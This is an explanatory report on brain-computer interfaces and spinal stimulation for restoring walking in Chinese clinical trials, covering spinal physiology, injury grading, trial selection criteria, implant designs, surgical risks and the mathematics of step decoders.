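# AI-powered brain-computer interfaces for restoring walking in Chinese trials

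## What an implant must replace when the spinal cord is damaged

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands for a device. For walking, the device may be an electrical stimulator over the spinal cord, an exoskeleton (a motorised frame worn on the legs that moves the joints), or both. Chinese start-ups and hospitals, including hospitals in Shanghai and Beijing, are testing such systems in people with paralysed legs. In May 2026, *Nature* reported that Chinese start-ups were speeding up work on algorithms for interfaces that help people walk and talk. It also reported that developers were adding language models (models trained on text to predict likely next words) to brain devices, and that small trials were under way.

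China already has one implanted BCI on the market, but it is not designed to restore walking. Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use* describes the approval of a device from the Shanghai company Neuracle for people with partial spinal cord injuries. Liu (2026), in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*, reports that the device restores hand movement through external equipment and that the first commercial operation took place at Shanghai's Huashan Hospital on 13 July 2026. Yicai Global's *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum* reported in December 2026 that about 120 people in China had lived with an implanted BCI for over a month. That figure covers the whole industry and does not show how many of them received an implant in order to walk.

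### How the nervous system produces a step

Circuits in the spinal cord generate the basic pattern of walking, in which flexor and extensor muscles alternate within each leg and the left leg alternates with the right. The brain starts and stops this pattern and controls its voluntary aspects. Receptors in the muscles, joints and skin provide information about the limbs and the ground. *Operation regimes of spinal circuits controlling locomotion* describes these roles and notes that how the circuits, brain and receptors interact remains poorly understood. Each step has a swing phase, when the foot is in the air and mainly the flexors are active, and a stance phase, when the extensors support the body.

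The commands come from several places in the brain. Pathways from the brainstem probably control most stereotyped walking, according to *Involvement of the reticulospinal system in the control of locomotion*, and pathways from the balance system contribute when balance is difficult. The motor cortex, the part of the brain's surface most closely tied to voluntary movement, has a larger role in walking in humans than in other mammals, as *Tapping into rhythm generation circuitry in humans during simulated weightlessness conditions* notes. Its contribution seems to be fairly specific. In *Modulation of leg trajectory by transcranial magnetic stimulation during walking*, magnetic pulses over the motor cortex at the start of the swing phase made the knee and toes rise higher, although the effect varied between people. *Cortical contributions to locomotor primitives in toddlers and adults* (Zandvoort,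 Daffertshofer and Dominici, 2022) examined four patterns of spinal activity during walking. Motor cortex activity was closely related to two of them, while the other two resembled the patterns of newborn stepping and showed no cortical involvement.

A recording of the motor cortex can capture the intention to step and perhaps some information about how high to lift the foot. But much of the control of rhythm and balance in ordinary walking probably never passes through the motor cortex, so the spinal circuits or the exoskeleton's own program must supply it.

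These circuits lie in the lumbosacral cord, the lowest part of the spinal cord. Motor neurons there send fibres out through the nerve roots to the leg muscles. The American Spinal Injury Association's examination form, the *ISNCSCI Worksheet* (2026), lists one key muscle group for each segment: the second lumbar segment (L2) for bending the hip, L3 for straightening the knee, L4 for raising the foot, L5 for extending the toes and the first sacral segment (S1) for pushing the foot down. Sensory fibres from the legs enter the cord through separate roots at the back, called the dorsal roots.

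Researchers have long disputed whether the human spinal cord can produce a walking rhythm by itself, as the cords of cats and mice can. Minassian, Bayart and colleagues (2023), in *Rare phenomena of central rhythm and pattern generation*, recorded muscle activity in a man with a complete injury at chest level who had a stimulator over the lumbar cord. The stimulator delivered steady pulses, about 29 per second in the two recordings the paper compares. The leg muscles fired together about once a second at one setting, while at another flexors alternated with extensors, and partly left with right, in a cycle of just over two seconds. Occasionally a group of muscles skipped a burst and then resumed on time, an error previously known only in animals. This suggests that one mechanism keeps time and another distributes the activity among the muscles. The recordings are good evidence that rhythm-generating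 circuits exist in people, but they come from one man and show only electrical activity in muscles, which is far short of a weight-bearing step.

### What an injury interrupts and what survives below it

Most spinal cord injuries spare the neurons in the lumbosacral cord that produce walking. The damage lies higher up, in the pathways that carry commands down to them. Lorach, Galvez and colleagues (2023) start from this observation in *Walking naturally after spinal cord injury using a brain–spine interface*. A replacement link between brain and cord could work because the brain can still form the intention to walk and the neurons that move the legs are still in place.

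Stimulation still needs working dorsal roots, spinal neurons, peripheral nerves and muscles. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Research progress on the effects of epidural electrical stimulation*, warn that severe damage to the bottom tip of the cord or to the bundle of roots below it, or advanced muscle wasting, may leave too little working tissue for the current to activate. They would still test such patients individually, since one recent patient with damage at the tip of the cord responded.

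Some fibres often survive across the injury as well, even when the patient cannot move. Epidural spinal stimulation makes use of these fibres. Electrodes resting on the outside of the dura, the tough membrane around the spinal cord, deliver electrical pulses. Gadot and Lu (2026) describe the mechanism in *Expanding Indications for Epidural Spinal Cord Stimulation in Spinal Cord Injury*. The pulses mainly excite large sensory fibres, rather than muscles, where the fibres enter the cord through the dorsal roots. These sensory fibres bring the spinal circuits closer to their firing threshold, so a command from the brain that was too weak to have any effect can then produce a movement.

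An injury also blocks sensory signals from the legs to the brain. People who cannot feel their legs have to watch them, and stimulation below the injury does not by itself restore feeling. Gadot and Lu cite a 2026 experiment at Brown University in which stimulation both above and below the injury produced leg sensations in time with movement, so three participants could tell where their legs were. The Lausanne system of Lorach and colleagues replaces only the path from the brain to the legs.

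### Complete and incomplete injuries

Doctors grade the severity of an injury from A to E on the ASIA Impairment Scale (AIS). The examiner tests light touch and pinprick at set points on the skin, scores the strength of five movements in each limb from 0 (total paralysis) to 5 (normal), and checks for feeling and voluntary contraction at the anus. The last check decides whether the injury counts as complete. The nerves there come from the very bottom of the cord (segments S4-5), so any feeling or voluntary contraction proves that some messages travel the cord's full length. An injury is complete if the examiner finds neither, and incomplete otherwise.

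The table below simplifies ASIA's grades. Its last column gives the share of people who regained functional walking without an implant, taken from *Who is going to walk?*, a review by Scivoletto, Tamburella and colleagues (2014). The review counted walking as functional if people could walk independently in the community, with or without braces and walking aids.

| AIS grade | What the examiner finds | Regained walking |
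|---|---|---|
| A (complete) | No feeling or voluntary contraction at S4-5 | 0% after neck injuries, 5% to 8.5% after lower ones |
| B (sensory incomplete) | Feeling at S4-5, but no movement more than three segments below the motor level | About 33% |
| C (motor incomplete) | Contraction at the anus, or feeling at S4-5 with some movement more than three segments below the motor level; fewer than half of the key muscles below the injury can work against gravity | About 75% |
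| D (motor incomplete) | As C, but at least half of those muscles can work against gravity | 80% to 100% |
| E (normal) | Normal results in a person with an earlier recorded injury | Not applicable |

These percentages apply to people whom doctors graded soon after the accident, and they vary considerably with the date of the first examination. Of those at grade A 72 hours after injury, 84% were still at grade A a year later, compared with 95% of those first examined at 30 days. Xie and colleagues report that most changes of grade occur within nine months of injury. A patient who receives an implant years later can therefore expect little further natural recovery, but for a patient with a recent injury, particularly at grade C, natural recovery is a plausible alternative explanation for any improvement.

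*International Standards for Neurological Classification of Spinal Cord Injury* (Snider, Kirshblum and colleagues, 2025) presents worked cases from ASIA's standards committee that show what people at these grades can do. One person at grade A, injured at T11, low in the chest region, has some feeling as far down as the first lumbar segment but cannot move either leg. The muscles above the injury work normally, except in one arm, which the person lost above the elbow for an unrelated reason. Another person, also injured at T11, is at grade C. This person's only remaining leg movement is turning the left hip outward, and none of the ten key leg muscles can work against gravity. So "motor incomplete" may describe someone who is far from being able to stand, though other people at the same grade are considerably stronger.

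A person with a complete injury, grade A, may still have some movement or feeling below it, as long as none reaches the lowest segments, according to ASIA's leaflet for patients, *The International Standards for Neurological Classification of Spinal Cord Injury (ISNCSCI)* (2022). *Mechanisms of Traumatic Spinal Cord Injury AIS Grade Conversion* notes that the height of the injury does not directly influence the grade, so a person at grade A may have normal or paralysed hands.

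A diagnosis of "complete" injury comes from a bedside examination and does not mean that the cord is severed. Xie and colleagues list an early study of four people, two at grade A and two at grade B, who regained some voluntary leg movement when their stimulators were on. Sparse fibres must have crossed the injury in all four, but not everyone at grade A necessarily has such fibres.

### Three designs and two ways of recording

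A brain-spine interface is a BCI whose commands control electrical stimulation of the spinal cord below the injury. In the Lausanne system, two implants with 64 electrodes each sit in the skull over the areas that control movement and send their signals by radio to a portable computer. There a decoder, an algorithm that estimates what the person intends to do from brain signals, adjusts the pulses from a 16-electrode lead over the lumbar cord. The participant, a 38-year-old man with an incomplete neck injury, had previously used the same kind of stimulation without a brain implant, and had to trigger it by lifting his heels. When the team compared the two methods, he reported that sensors on his feet often switched the stimulation at the wrong moment, and the decoder largely corrected the timing.

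In the second design, the decoder drives an exoskeleton. Its motors bend the hips and knees, so the frame can move a leg through a step even if the muscles contribute nothing. The design is therefore suitable, in principle, for people whose nerves or muscles could not respond to spinal stimulation. For the same reason, a patient's ability to step in the frame is not evidence about the state of the spinal cord.

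Some teams combine the two, using stimulation to activate the muscles while the frame guides the joints. Gadot and Lu mention a 2025 case series that combined epidural stimulation with robotic gait training, trunk exercises and motor imagery (imagining a movement, such as lifting the left leg) in people with long-standing complete injuries. The series reported greater gains from the combination. The frame provides stability that stimulated muscles may lack, but it is hard to tell how much of a given step came from the motors and how much from the patient.

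Any of these designs can take its signal from inside or outside the skull. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes under the skull, on or just above the surface of the brain. Electroencephalography (EEG) records through the scalp, usually with a cap, and needs no surgery. For the Lausanne implants, surgeons cut two circular openings in the skull, each 5 cm across, and the patient went home the next day. The surgery gave the team signals that stayed stable for most of a year.

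Lorach and colleagues consider scalp recording (EEG) poorly suited to everyday use, because signal quality drops when the wearer moves and the equipment is impractical. Their view should not be treated as neutral, since they had built an implant and some of them work for companies in the field. They acknowledge that earlier groups saw neurological recovery when they linked EEG to an exoskeleton or to muscle stimulation during gait training. EEG may therefore be good enough for training sessions in a clinic, even if it is too unreliable for daily life.

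### Three meanings of "walking again"

Reports of these trials tend to use the same words for three different results. In one, a machine's motors move the legs. The patient's intention may start the movement, but the legs do not move without the motors.

Stimulation can also enable the patient to move the legs. The patient's own muscles produce the movement, and surviving nerve fibres may add to the effect, but the ability usually depends on the current. Gadot and Lu note that it often disappears within seconds of switching the stimulation off. In early tests, the Lausanne participant could not take a single step when the team turned the interface off, although the decoder still detected his attempts.

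The remaining result is device-off recovery, meaning movement or feeling that the patient keeps when the decoder, stimulator and exoskeleton are all off. After 40 training sessions over 15 weeks, the same man could also walk 10 metres on crutches without stimulation or anyone's help. Gadot and Lu write that nobody had shown his benefit to outlast the stimulation, but the original paper reports this test with the stimulation off. Before the brain implant, years of stimulation and training had already given him some mobility with the current off, but his progress had stalled. His further gain is therefore interesting, though with one participant and no comparison group, the study cannot separate the effect of the interface from that of 40 more sessions of physiotherapy. The same research team treated nine other people with stimulation and intensive training but no brain implant, and four of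 them recovered walking without stimulation.

ASIA's committee distinguishes between the last two results in a companion article, Snider, Kirshblum and colleagues (2025), in *International Standards for Neurological Classification of Spinal Cord Injury*. It says examiners should, where possible, grade an injury with stimulators and BCIs inactive. For example, a person with a grade B injury at T9 who can bend the hips only during stimulation stays at grade B. If the movement persists with the stimulator off, the grade becomes C. Nobody yet knows how long such after-effects last, so the committee also asks researchers to state how much time passed between the treatment and the examination.

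Even a real improvement in grade often does not restore walking. Scivoletto and colleagues cite a study in which only 14% of people who converted from grade A to an incomplete injury recovered any walking function.

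## Choosing patients and placing the electrodes

The trial at Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing combines a brain implant, epidural spinal stimulation and an exoskeleton, and has places for three patients. Clinical Trials Finder's *BCI-Assisted SCS-EXS for Gait Optimization*, a copy of the trial's registry entry (NCT06939660), lists eight inclusion criteria and twenty exclusion criteria. Together, these select people who are unlikely to recover much further unaided but whose brain, nerves and legs are healthy enough to use the equipment.

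### Who may enter the Beijing trial

Candidates must be 14 to 65 years old and at least six months past their injury, which may result from an accident, inflammation, a tumour, blood vessel disease or earlier medical treatment. They must be at AIS grade A, B or C. Most people at grade D, who are excluded, regain walking without an implant. Candidates must also have done at least a month of continuous conventional rehabilitation, for three hours or more a day, with no significant improvement in movement over the past two months.

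The entry gives no reasons for its rules, but the waiting period and the requirement that rehabilitation has failed are plainly meant to separate the effect of the implants from natural recovery. The separation is imperfect, because someone who enters at six months is still within the nine months in which most natural changes of grade occur. A separate trial of the same brain implant, at Nanfang Hospital in southern China, is stricter and accepts people with paralysed arms and legs only after a year without improvement (华 and 孙, 2026, *北脑一号”开启高位截瘫患者临床试验*).

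Several exclusions concern parts of the body the system depends on. Disease of the nerves, blood vessels or bones of the legs rules a candidate out, as does a joint contracture, a permanent stiffening that would stop an exoskeleton from bending the leg. Damage to more than half of the brain's movement areas also disqualifies a candidate, since the decoder needs a signal from them. *Motor Recovery After a Hemispherectomy*, a review of recovery after surgery on one half of the brain, notes that decoding intended movement from electrodes under the skull is relatively straightforward when the brain is intact. The Xuanwu list also covers damage to three language areas, perhaps because participants have to follow spoken instructions, and to the internal capsule, a bundle of fibres that carries commands down from the cortex. A brain-spine interface would bypass damage to the capsule, so this rule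 is probably meant to ensure that the spinal injury alone explains the paralysis.

Other rules reduce the danger of the operation. The trial excludes people who take anticoagulants or whose blood clots poorly, because bleeding inside the skull or spinal canal can compress the brain or the cord. It also excludes anyone who has had a severe infection in the previous four weeks, or a stroke, deep vein thrombosis or a clot in the lungs in the previous year. People with pacemakers, drug pumps, cochlear implants or sacral nerve stimulators cannot join either, presumably because two electronic implants may interfere with each other. Some people with spinal injuries rely on a sacral stimulator to control the bladder, and they would have to choose between keeping it and joining the trial.

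People who will need magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) while the devices are in place cannot take part, because the scanner's magnetic field and radio pulses can heat electrodes or damage electronics. Taking part means giving up the best way of examining the brain and spinal cord, which matters most to someone whose injury came from a tumour and who needs follow-up scans. It also means researchers cannot use MRI to look for changes in the cord while a participant trains.

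Participants also need a secondary education and a score of at least 22 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory, attention and language. A score above 20 on a standard depression questionnaire excludes them, as do other major psychiatric illnesses. Part of the reason is the training schedule of an hour a day, five days a week, for a year. But spinal injury often leads to depression, so the depression limit excludes many of the people these implants are meant for.

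### Fudan's volunteers and the effect of selection

Fudan University has published much less about its trial in Shanghai. The trial aims to test whether epidural stimulation is safe and effective for restoring movement, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). The fullest account of recruitment is *复旦AI4S突破* (复旦大学, 2025), an article in the university's newspaper. More than 300 people applied after the first public call for volunteers, and the team chose among them by age, medical condition, mental health and other factors. Jia Fumin, who leads the project, said the device is suitable only for adults. All those selected were men born in the 1990s.

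Neither the newspaper article nor the university's other announcements of the operations give a registration number. Without a registry entry, outsiders cannot compare the team's results with the criteria and outcome measures it set in advance.

The team had operated on only four people by September 2026, according to *复旦大学团队用脑脊接口技术让瘫痪患者恢复行走* (陈 and 栾, 2026), so at most about 1% of the original applicants had received an implant. Xuanwu reportedly has a similar queue, with 300 to 400 people in its database for about 10 places, although its registry entry lists only three places.

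Selection on this scale limits how far the results apply to other patients. Fudan's participants trained for five to seven hours a day, which requires physical stamina, time away from work and relatives who can help. A 60-year-old who lives alone, or a woman with fragile bones after years in a wheelchair, may respond differently to the same stimulation. People who volunteer for experimental brain surgery are also probably more determined than average.

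The patients were favourable candidates in other respects, but their injuries were difficult. The first Fudan patient had been completely paralysed in both legs for two years, and Xuanwu's first patient for longer, so both teams began with cases in which spontaneous recovery was unlikely. The second Fudan patient had severely wasted leg muscles, and the third had screws from an earlier fracture repair close to the planned electrode site. 海峡都市报's *全球首例 截瘫患者重新走起来了* (2025), a newspaper report from Fujian province, says that both problems worried the clinicians, who went ahead anyway. Neither team has published a list of the people it rejected and why, which readers would need to judge how far the results apply to anyone else.

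### A film on the dura or two thin electrodes

Xuanwu's patients receive Beinao-1, an implant that the Chinese Institute for Brain Research developed with the Beijing company NeuCyber NeuroTech. Its electrodes form a flexible film with 128 channels, or recording points. In *聚焦前沿赛道 北京打造全球脑机接口创新与产业高地* (*China Securities Journal*), 傅 describes the film as smaller than half a palm. The film lies on the dura, and a coin-sized unit fixed to the skull collects the signals and transmits them wirelessly. The surgeon can close the scalp completely over the implant, leaving no cable through the skin that could let in bacteria.

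Some press reports, including *Homegrown BCI system set to expand* (Cheng, 2026), describe the film as lying directly on the surface of the brain. The developers describe it as lying outside the dura, as does Wang (2026) in *China's Beinao-1 brain-computer interface enters registered trials*. The difference matters for safety because an electrode outside the dura never touches brain tissue and leaves that membrane intact as a barrier against infection.

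Recording from this position loses some detail because each recording point picks up the summed activity of a large population of neurons, blurred by the dura and the fluid beneath it. Electrodes that penetrate the tissue can record the firing of single neurons. Beinao-2, a 512-channel implant that the same developers were testing in animals in mid-2026, is designed to do this. But a film samples a broad area, so the decoder can use neighbouring channels if some record nothing useful, and the surgeon does not have to hit one exact spot.

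Another disadvantage of the film for walking is that it lies on the brain's outer surface, further from many leg neurons than it would be from those that control the hand. The leg area is at the top of the motor cortex, near the midline, and much of it faces into the cleft between the two halves of the brain. Each half mainly controls the opposite leg, so it is desirable to cover both sides, but the registry entry gives the position only as the motor cortex.

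Fudan's team uses two electrodes, each about 1 mm in diameter, in place of a film. The articles on its work all report that the electrodes go into the motor area, and 海峡都市报 specifies that they sit inside the brain. None gives their depth or the number of contacts on each. If they do enter the tissue, they could sit closer to the leg neurons than any film on the dura and need much smaller openings in the skull. They would also damage a narrow track of tissue on the way in and carry a small risk of bleeding inside the brain, which an epidural film largely avoids.

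Two thin electrodes also sample very little of the cortex, so accurate placement matters more. The team acknowledges that electrodes ready for human use have few channels, and it presents its decoding algorithm partly as a way to compensate. The review *Deep Brain Stimulation and Brain–Spine Interface for Functional Restoration* describes how teams locate the areas that control the limbs before implanting electrodes, using computed tomography and magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of active neurons.

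Jia's team contrasts its approach with the Swiss implant of 2023. The university's newspaper says the Swiss implant's two skull openings leave a combined wound the size of two palms, which it describes as very prone to infection. The newspaper gives no infection rates for either system, so its claim rests only on the size of the wound.

An earlier article in the same newspaper, 复旦大学's *脑脊接口获突破，瘫痪者有望重新行走* (2024), explains that existing systems use two brain recorders and a separate spinal stimulator, which Fudan's Jia eventually wants to merge into a single unit mounted in the skull. Later reports credit this "three-in-one" device with the short operations. But the March 2025 article lists finishing the device and having it independently tested among the team's next steps, so the first patients may have received the thin electrodes without the finished unit.

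### Electrodes over the spinal cord

The spinal hardware is closer to ordinary medical practice. Yu Yong, the surgeon who placed the spinal electrodes in Fudan's first operation, had been implanting such electrodes for about four years, mainly to treat severe nerve pain.

Xuanwu uses a "5-6-5 paddle", a flat strip with 16 contacts in three columns of five, six and five. It lies outside the dura at T11 to L2. These labels almost certainly refer to vertebrae, not cord segments, because a paddle over cord segments T11 to L2 would miss most of the segments that straighten the knee and move the foot. The cord is shorter than the spine and ends near the first or second lumbar vertebra, so the segments that control the legs lie higher than the vertebrae with the same names, roughly level with the lowest thoracic vertebrae and the first lumbar vertebra.

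The three columns of contacts let the stimulator activate one side more than the other. Current from an outer column mainly reaches the dorsal roots on that side, and contacts at different heights on the strip reach roots that serve different muscles.

The best position for the paddle varies from person to person. 陈 and 栾 explain that the nerve roots differ in length, course and spacing, and that a surgeon cannot predict these differences from a patient's height or build. Fudan's team therefore scans each patient with MRI before surgery. An algorithm reconstructs each nerve root from the scans, and the surgeons use this model to choose the target and to guide the electrode during the operation. The team has released its data and root models for other researchers to use.

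### The operations

Both hospitals implant the brain and spinal electrodes in a single session. Xuanwu first did so in May 2025, in an operation that Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) calls the world's first simultaneous implantation of Beinao-1 and a spinal stimulation system. The claim holds only for that pair of devices, because Fudan's team had already implanted brain and spinal electrodes together on 8 January. Xuanwu's registry entry lists the brain implant first and the spinal paddle second, followed by calibration and then training. It does not give the length of the operation.

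At Fudan's Zhongshan Hospital, Yu placed the spinal electrode and a colleague, Hu Fan, placed those in the brain. Two more operations followed there in February. The fourth was on 3 March at Huashan Hospital, according to the university, or at Zhongshan, according to CGTN.

Sources differ on how long the first operation lasted. The university's newspaper reported about four hours, against an expected six, and Fudan University's *Fudan’s AI Empowered BSI Enables Paralyzed Patients to Walk* (2025) also gives four. In an interview in Fudan University's *Fudan’s Brain-Spine Interface Granted US FDA’s Breakthrough Therapy Designation* (2025), Jia later recalled two hours, against an expected four or five, though the article's introduction gives four. The report in 海峡都市报 contains both figures. The shorter figure may exclude anaesthesia and preparation, but no source explains the difference.

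A single session spares the patient a second anaesthetic and recovery. Fudan's newspaper counts this as an advantage over the Swiss procedure, in which the two operations were about two years apart. That comparison is not quite fair, because the gap reflects the Swiss participant's earlier treatment with stimulation alone, and the method does not require it. Separate operations also let researchers measure what stimulation achieves by itself before they add the brain signal.

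### Infection, lost signals and removal

Any of these operations can cause bleeding, infection or a bad reaction to the anaesthetic. Infection around an implant is especially hard to treat because bacteria can settle on its surface, where antibiotics reach them poorly, and surgeons may have to remove the device. A patient with a combined system has hardware at two sites, and an infection at either one could end the treatment.

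Electrodes can also move. A spinal paddle that shifts by a few millimetres may activate different roots from those the team selected, so that a command to lift the foot produces a different movement. The best-known case in the brain involves the American company Neuralink, whose implant has fine threads that penetrate the cortex. Medical Device Network reports that some of the threads in its first patient pulled back out of the tissue and the device began to lose function. Beinao-1's film could lift away from the dura or shift across it, although it cannot fail in quite the same way as Neuralink's threads because it is not anchored in moving brain tissue.

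Scar tissue is a slower threat to the signal. The researcher Gao Xiaorong told 环球网, a Chinese news site, that the immune system treats an electrode as a foreign body, and that the resulting inflammation and scarring can weaken the recording until the device fails. Gao added that the consequences are worse for someone who is walking. Losing the signal mid-step may cause a fall, rather than just the wait it would cause someone moving a cursor.

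The developers of Beinao-1 report that more than 98% of its channels work when doctors first switch it on, which would be at least 126 of the 128. They have not announced how many still work after a year or two, which would be a more useful figure for a permanent implant. Xinhua reports a total of 65,000 hours of safe operation in nearly 30 people, an average of only about three months per person if the devices ran continuously. Reports differ on the number of implants. In the same week of June 2026, Cheng counted 16 and Wang reported nearly 30.

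Luo Minmin, who directs the institute behind Beinao-1, told the *China Securities Journal* in May that the device itself had caused no serious side effects in 20 patients. This wording may leave out harm from the surgery. Twenty patients are also too few to rule out a fairly common complication. If a complication affects each patient with probability *p*, the chance that *n* patients all avoid it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 20 patients, this chance falls below 5% only when *p* exceeds about 14%, so a clean record is still compatible with a complication that affects one patient in eight. For the three places in Xuanwu's trial, the corresponding limit is 63%.

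Removal of the implants has received little public attention. Xuanwu's scheduled assessments end at 12 months, and its registry entry does not specify who would maintain the implants after that or remove them if they failed. Removal requires more surgery on the head and spine, through tissue scarred since the first operation. Jia hopes that some patients will eventually recover enough to do without the device. Other patients whose implants work well will need them maintained long term and probably replaced.

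### How many people would accept the surgery

Many people with paralysis seem willing to take these risks. In *Perception of Brain-Computer Interface Implantation Surgery for Motor, Sensory, and Autonomic Restoration*, Lin, Tran and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 people in the United States, all more than six months after a stroke or spinal cord injury. They described a hypothetical ECoG implant and asked respondents how likely they would be to have the operation if it restored various abilities.

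| Ability restored | Very or moderately likely to have surgery |
|---|---|
| Standing | 79% |
| Walking at a constant speed | 88% |
| Walking at various speeds | 86% |
| Walking at various speeds and turning | 92% |
| Feeling in the legs | 73% |
| Control of bladder and bowel | 98% |

Respondents' willingness did not differ significantly with the amount of function offered or the severity of their disability. Bladder and bowel control attracted more of them than any form of walking, though the walking trials are not designed to restore that control. Their worries included the risks of surgery (77%) and the durability of the device (62%).

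These figures probably overstate how many people would join a trial like Xuanwu's. The researchers worded each question as if the implant would work, but a trial participant may have the operation and gain nothing. They recruited mainly through clinics, rehabilitation centres and support groups, where people may be more open than average to new treatments. About half the sample had survived a stroke, and only seven people reported a grade A spinal injury.

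Lin and colleagues were uneasy about the enthusiasm they found. They warn that people with severe disabilities may be especially receptive to optimistic accounts of new technology and may consent before they understand how little doctors know. The risk is greater when hundreds of people compete for a few places, because applicants may fear that asking hard questions about infection or removal will lose them a place.

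## Reading the intention to step from brain signals

Once surgeons have placed the electrodes, the decoder must estimate several times a second whether the person is trying to step, and with which leg. It relies on the fact that when someone moves or tries to move, slow rhythms over the part of the motor cortex that controls the movement fairly consistently weaken and fast activity strengthens. In *Real-Time Brain-Computer Interface Control of Walking Exoskeleton with Bilateral Sensory Feedback*, Lim, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded this change over the leg areas of the motor cortex in a woman who made stepping movements in bed. Signal power fell in the 30–50 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) range and rose in the 80–160 Hz range.

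Most teams say little about how their software detects this change. But Lorach and colleagues published the equations of the Lausanne decoder, so outsiders can see how it turns electrode signals into commands.

### From voltage to features

The radio link could not carry the signals from all 64 electrodes of each Lausanne implant at full speed, so the team used 32 on each side and sampled each one 586 times a second. A band-pass filter kept frequencies from 1 to 300 Hz, which at this sampling rate mainly means removing slow drift. A simple digital filter is a weighted sum of recent samples:

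y(c, t) = Σ h(n) × x(c, t − n)

Here x is the voltage on channel c at time t, the sum runs over the last few samples n, and the weights h determine which frequencies remain.

The recording also contains artefacts, electrical signals that do not come from the brain. They come from jaw and neck muscles, mains wiring, and the pulses of the stimulator itself. A common remedy is to subtract the average of all C channels from each one:

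z(c, t) = y(c, t) − (1/C) × Σ y(j, t)

This removes interference that reaches every electrode equally, such as mains hum, but not electrical activity from a muscle near one edge of the implant. The Lausanne decoder goes straight from the filter to the frequency analysis, and the team handled artefacts through the training data instead. The participant talked and moved his hands and trunk during the three minutes of recordings that the team labelled as "rest", so the classifier learned not to treat these signals as an intention to step. Lim and colleagues' system also stimulated the brain to create sensations in the legs, so it alternated between stimulating and decoding to keep the pulses out of the recording.

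Artefacts are most misleading when they coincide with the movement itself, because a classifier can then score well by detecting the noise that moving creates. *Brain decoder controls spinal cord stimulation*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes how researchers there checked an EEG decoder for this problem. They trained it on people extending a leg, then tested it while the same people only imagined doing so. Training on imagined movement is the obvious option for patients who cannot move their legs, but researchers then have no visible movement to confirm when each attempt began.

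The next stage measures how strong each rhythm is. The Lausanne software compares the recording with wavelets, short waves that fade out at both ends, at 24 frequencies between 2 and 200 Hz:

A(c, f, t) = |Σ z(c, s) × w(f, s − t)|

A is the amplitude of frequency f on channel c around time t, and its square is the power. (In the Lausanne system, z is the filtered signal y.) Every 100 milliseconds (ms), the software analyses the latest 200 to 500 ms of signal and keeps two to five time points. It produces a list of features, X(t), whose length is the number of channels times the number of frequencies times the number of time points. With 64 channels, the list contains 3,072 to 7,680 numbers.

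Many of these numbers contain little information about the legs. To find the useful ones, the team asked the participant to attempt hip, knee and ankle movements on each side, about 57 times each. The informative electrodes lay along the inner edge of each implant, nearest the midline, which fits the position of the leg area. Attempted arm movements changed the signal at the outer edge.

Lim and colleagues argue that electrodes should go into the cleft between the brain's two halves, where much of the area that controls the legs lies. They note that two earlier ECoG systems for walking, which recorded from the brain's outer surface, decoded less accurately than an EEG system. Their participant, who had epilepsy, already had electrode grids in the cleft for medical reasons, and 15 of the 128 contacts were enough to decode stepping. But she was not paralysed and actually moved her legs, so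 part of the signal may have been sensation from them, which many people with spinal injuries would lack.

A brain-computer interface can also work without leg signals. *Brain-Computer interface control of stepping from invasive electrocorticography upper-limb motor imagery* (Cajigas, Davis and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a 24-year-old man with a grade A neck injury could start stepping in a walking device by imagining arm movements. Imagined arm movements may be adequate as an on-off switch, but the user has to learn a command unrelated to walking, and the decoder may confuse it with an ordinary attempt to use the arms.

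### From features to a command

For walking, the Lausanne decoder distinguishes three states: rest, bending the left hip and bending the right hip. It gives each state k a score, which is a weighted sum of all the features, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

d(k, t) = β(k) · X(t) + b(k)

p(k, t) = exp(d(k, t)) / Σ exp(d(i, t))

The weights β and the constants b come from calibration. This is a linear classifier, one of the simplest tools in machine learning.

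Used alone, it would treat each tenth of a second in isolation, and its output would flicker. A hidden Markov model steadies it by taking the previous estimate into account. During calibration the software counts how often the requested state changes, which gives T(j→k), the probability of passing from state j to state k in one time step. The new estimate is

q(k, t) ∝ p(k, t) × Σ T(j→k) × q(j, t − 1)

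where the sum runs over all states j, and the sign ∝ means that the software rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a Markov model has only two states, rest and step, with a 5% chance of switching between them at each time step. The decoder puts the probability of rest at 99% when the classifier gives "step" a probability of 80%. The Markov model raises the estimate for "step" to only 20%. If the classifier gives the same result again, the estimate rises to 55%, and a third time raises it to 82%. A brief error therefore has little effect, but the decoder can still detect a sustained intention after a few tenths of a second. Speech decoders can use a language model for a similar purpose, but step decoders have to rely on a small table of probabilities.

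For exercises in a seated position, the team added a separate regression for each joint, which estimates the size and direction of the intended movement:

φ(k, t) = g(k) · X(t) + m(k)

U(k, t) = φ(k, t) × q(k, t) × Π (1 − q(i, t))

The weights g and constants m again come from calibration, and the product runs over every state other than k. If the decoder assigns a probability of 90% to the left hip and 10% to the right, the command keeps 81% of its strength. If it assigns 50% to each, the command keeps 25%.

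The team removed these regressions for walking because a person does not need to lift both legs at once. The probability of the most likely state then set the strength of the stimulation, within limits the researchers chose. In the paper's "proportional control" of walking, the current therefore rises with the decoder's estimated probability that the man is stepping, not with a separate estimate of how high he wants to lift his foot. That probability and the intended height are likely to rise together, since a stronger effort should change the signals more.

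An exoskeleton that can only perform whole steps needs a yes-or-no command. Lim and colleagues used two thresholds. Their exoskeleton began to walk when the probability of "move" rose above the upper one and stopped when it fell below the lower one:

move if P > T(start); rest if P < T(stop); otherwise no change

The gap prevents a probability that hovers around a single threshold from starting and stopping the legs repeatedly.

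### What the Lausanne decoder achieved

The participant had injured his neck at C5/C6 in a cycling accident ten years earlier. Lim and colleagues classify the injury as grade C and stress that he had kept considerable movement. In the first session after surgery, he could bend the hips of a figure on a screen. When the team connected the stimulator, he controlled his own hip muscles while lying down, and accuracy reached 97% after 90 seconds of calibration. The decoder distinguished seven states (hip, knee and ankle on each side, plus rest) with 74% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing, and a delay of 1.1 seconds.

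After five minutes of calibration, the man could lift his feet while standing. His hip muscles were then five times as active as without the interface, though this comparison rests on three attempts under each condition. According to Fierce Biotech's *'Quite science fiction'*, Lorach said at a press briefing that the man was walking naturally after seven minutes of training.

The accuracy figures don't account for delay, because the team shifted either the decoded state or the on-screen instruction in time to get the best match before comparing them. A decoder that always gave the correct state one second late would score 100%. The delay of 1.1 seconds is as important as the accuracy, and it probably includes the man's own reaction time.

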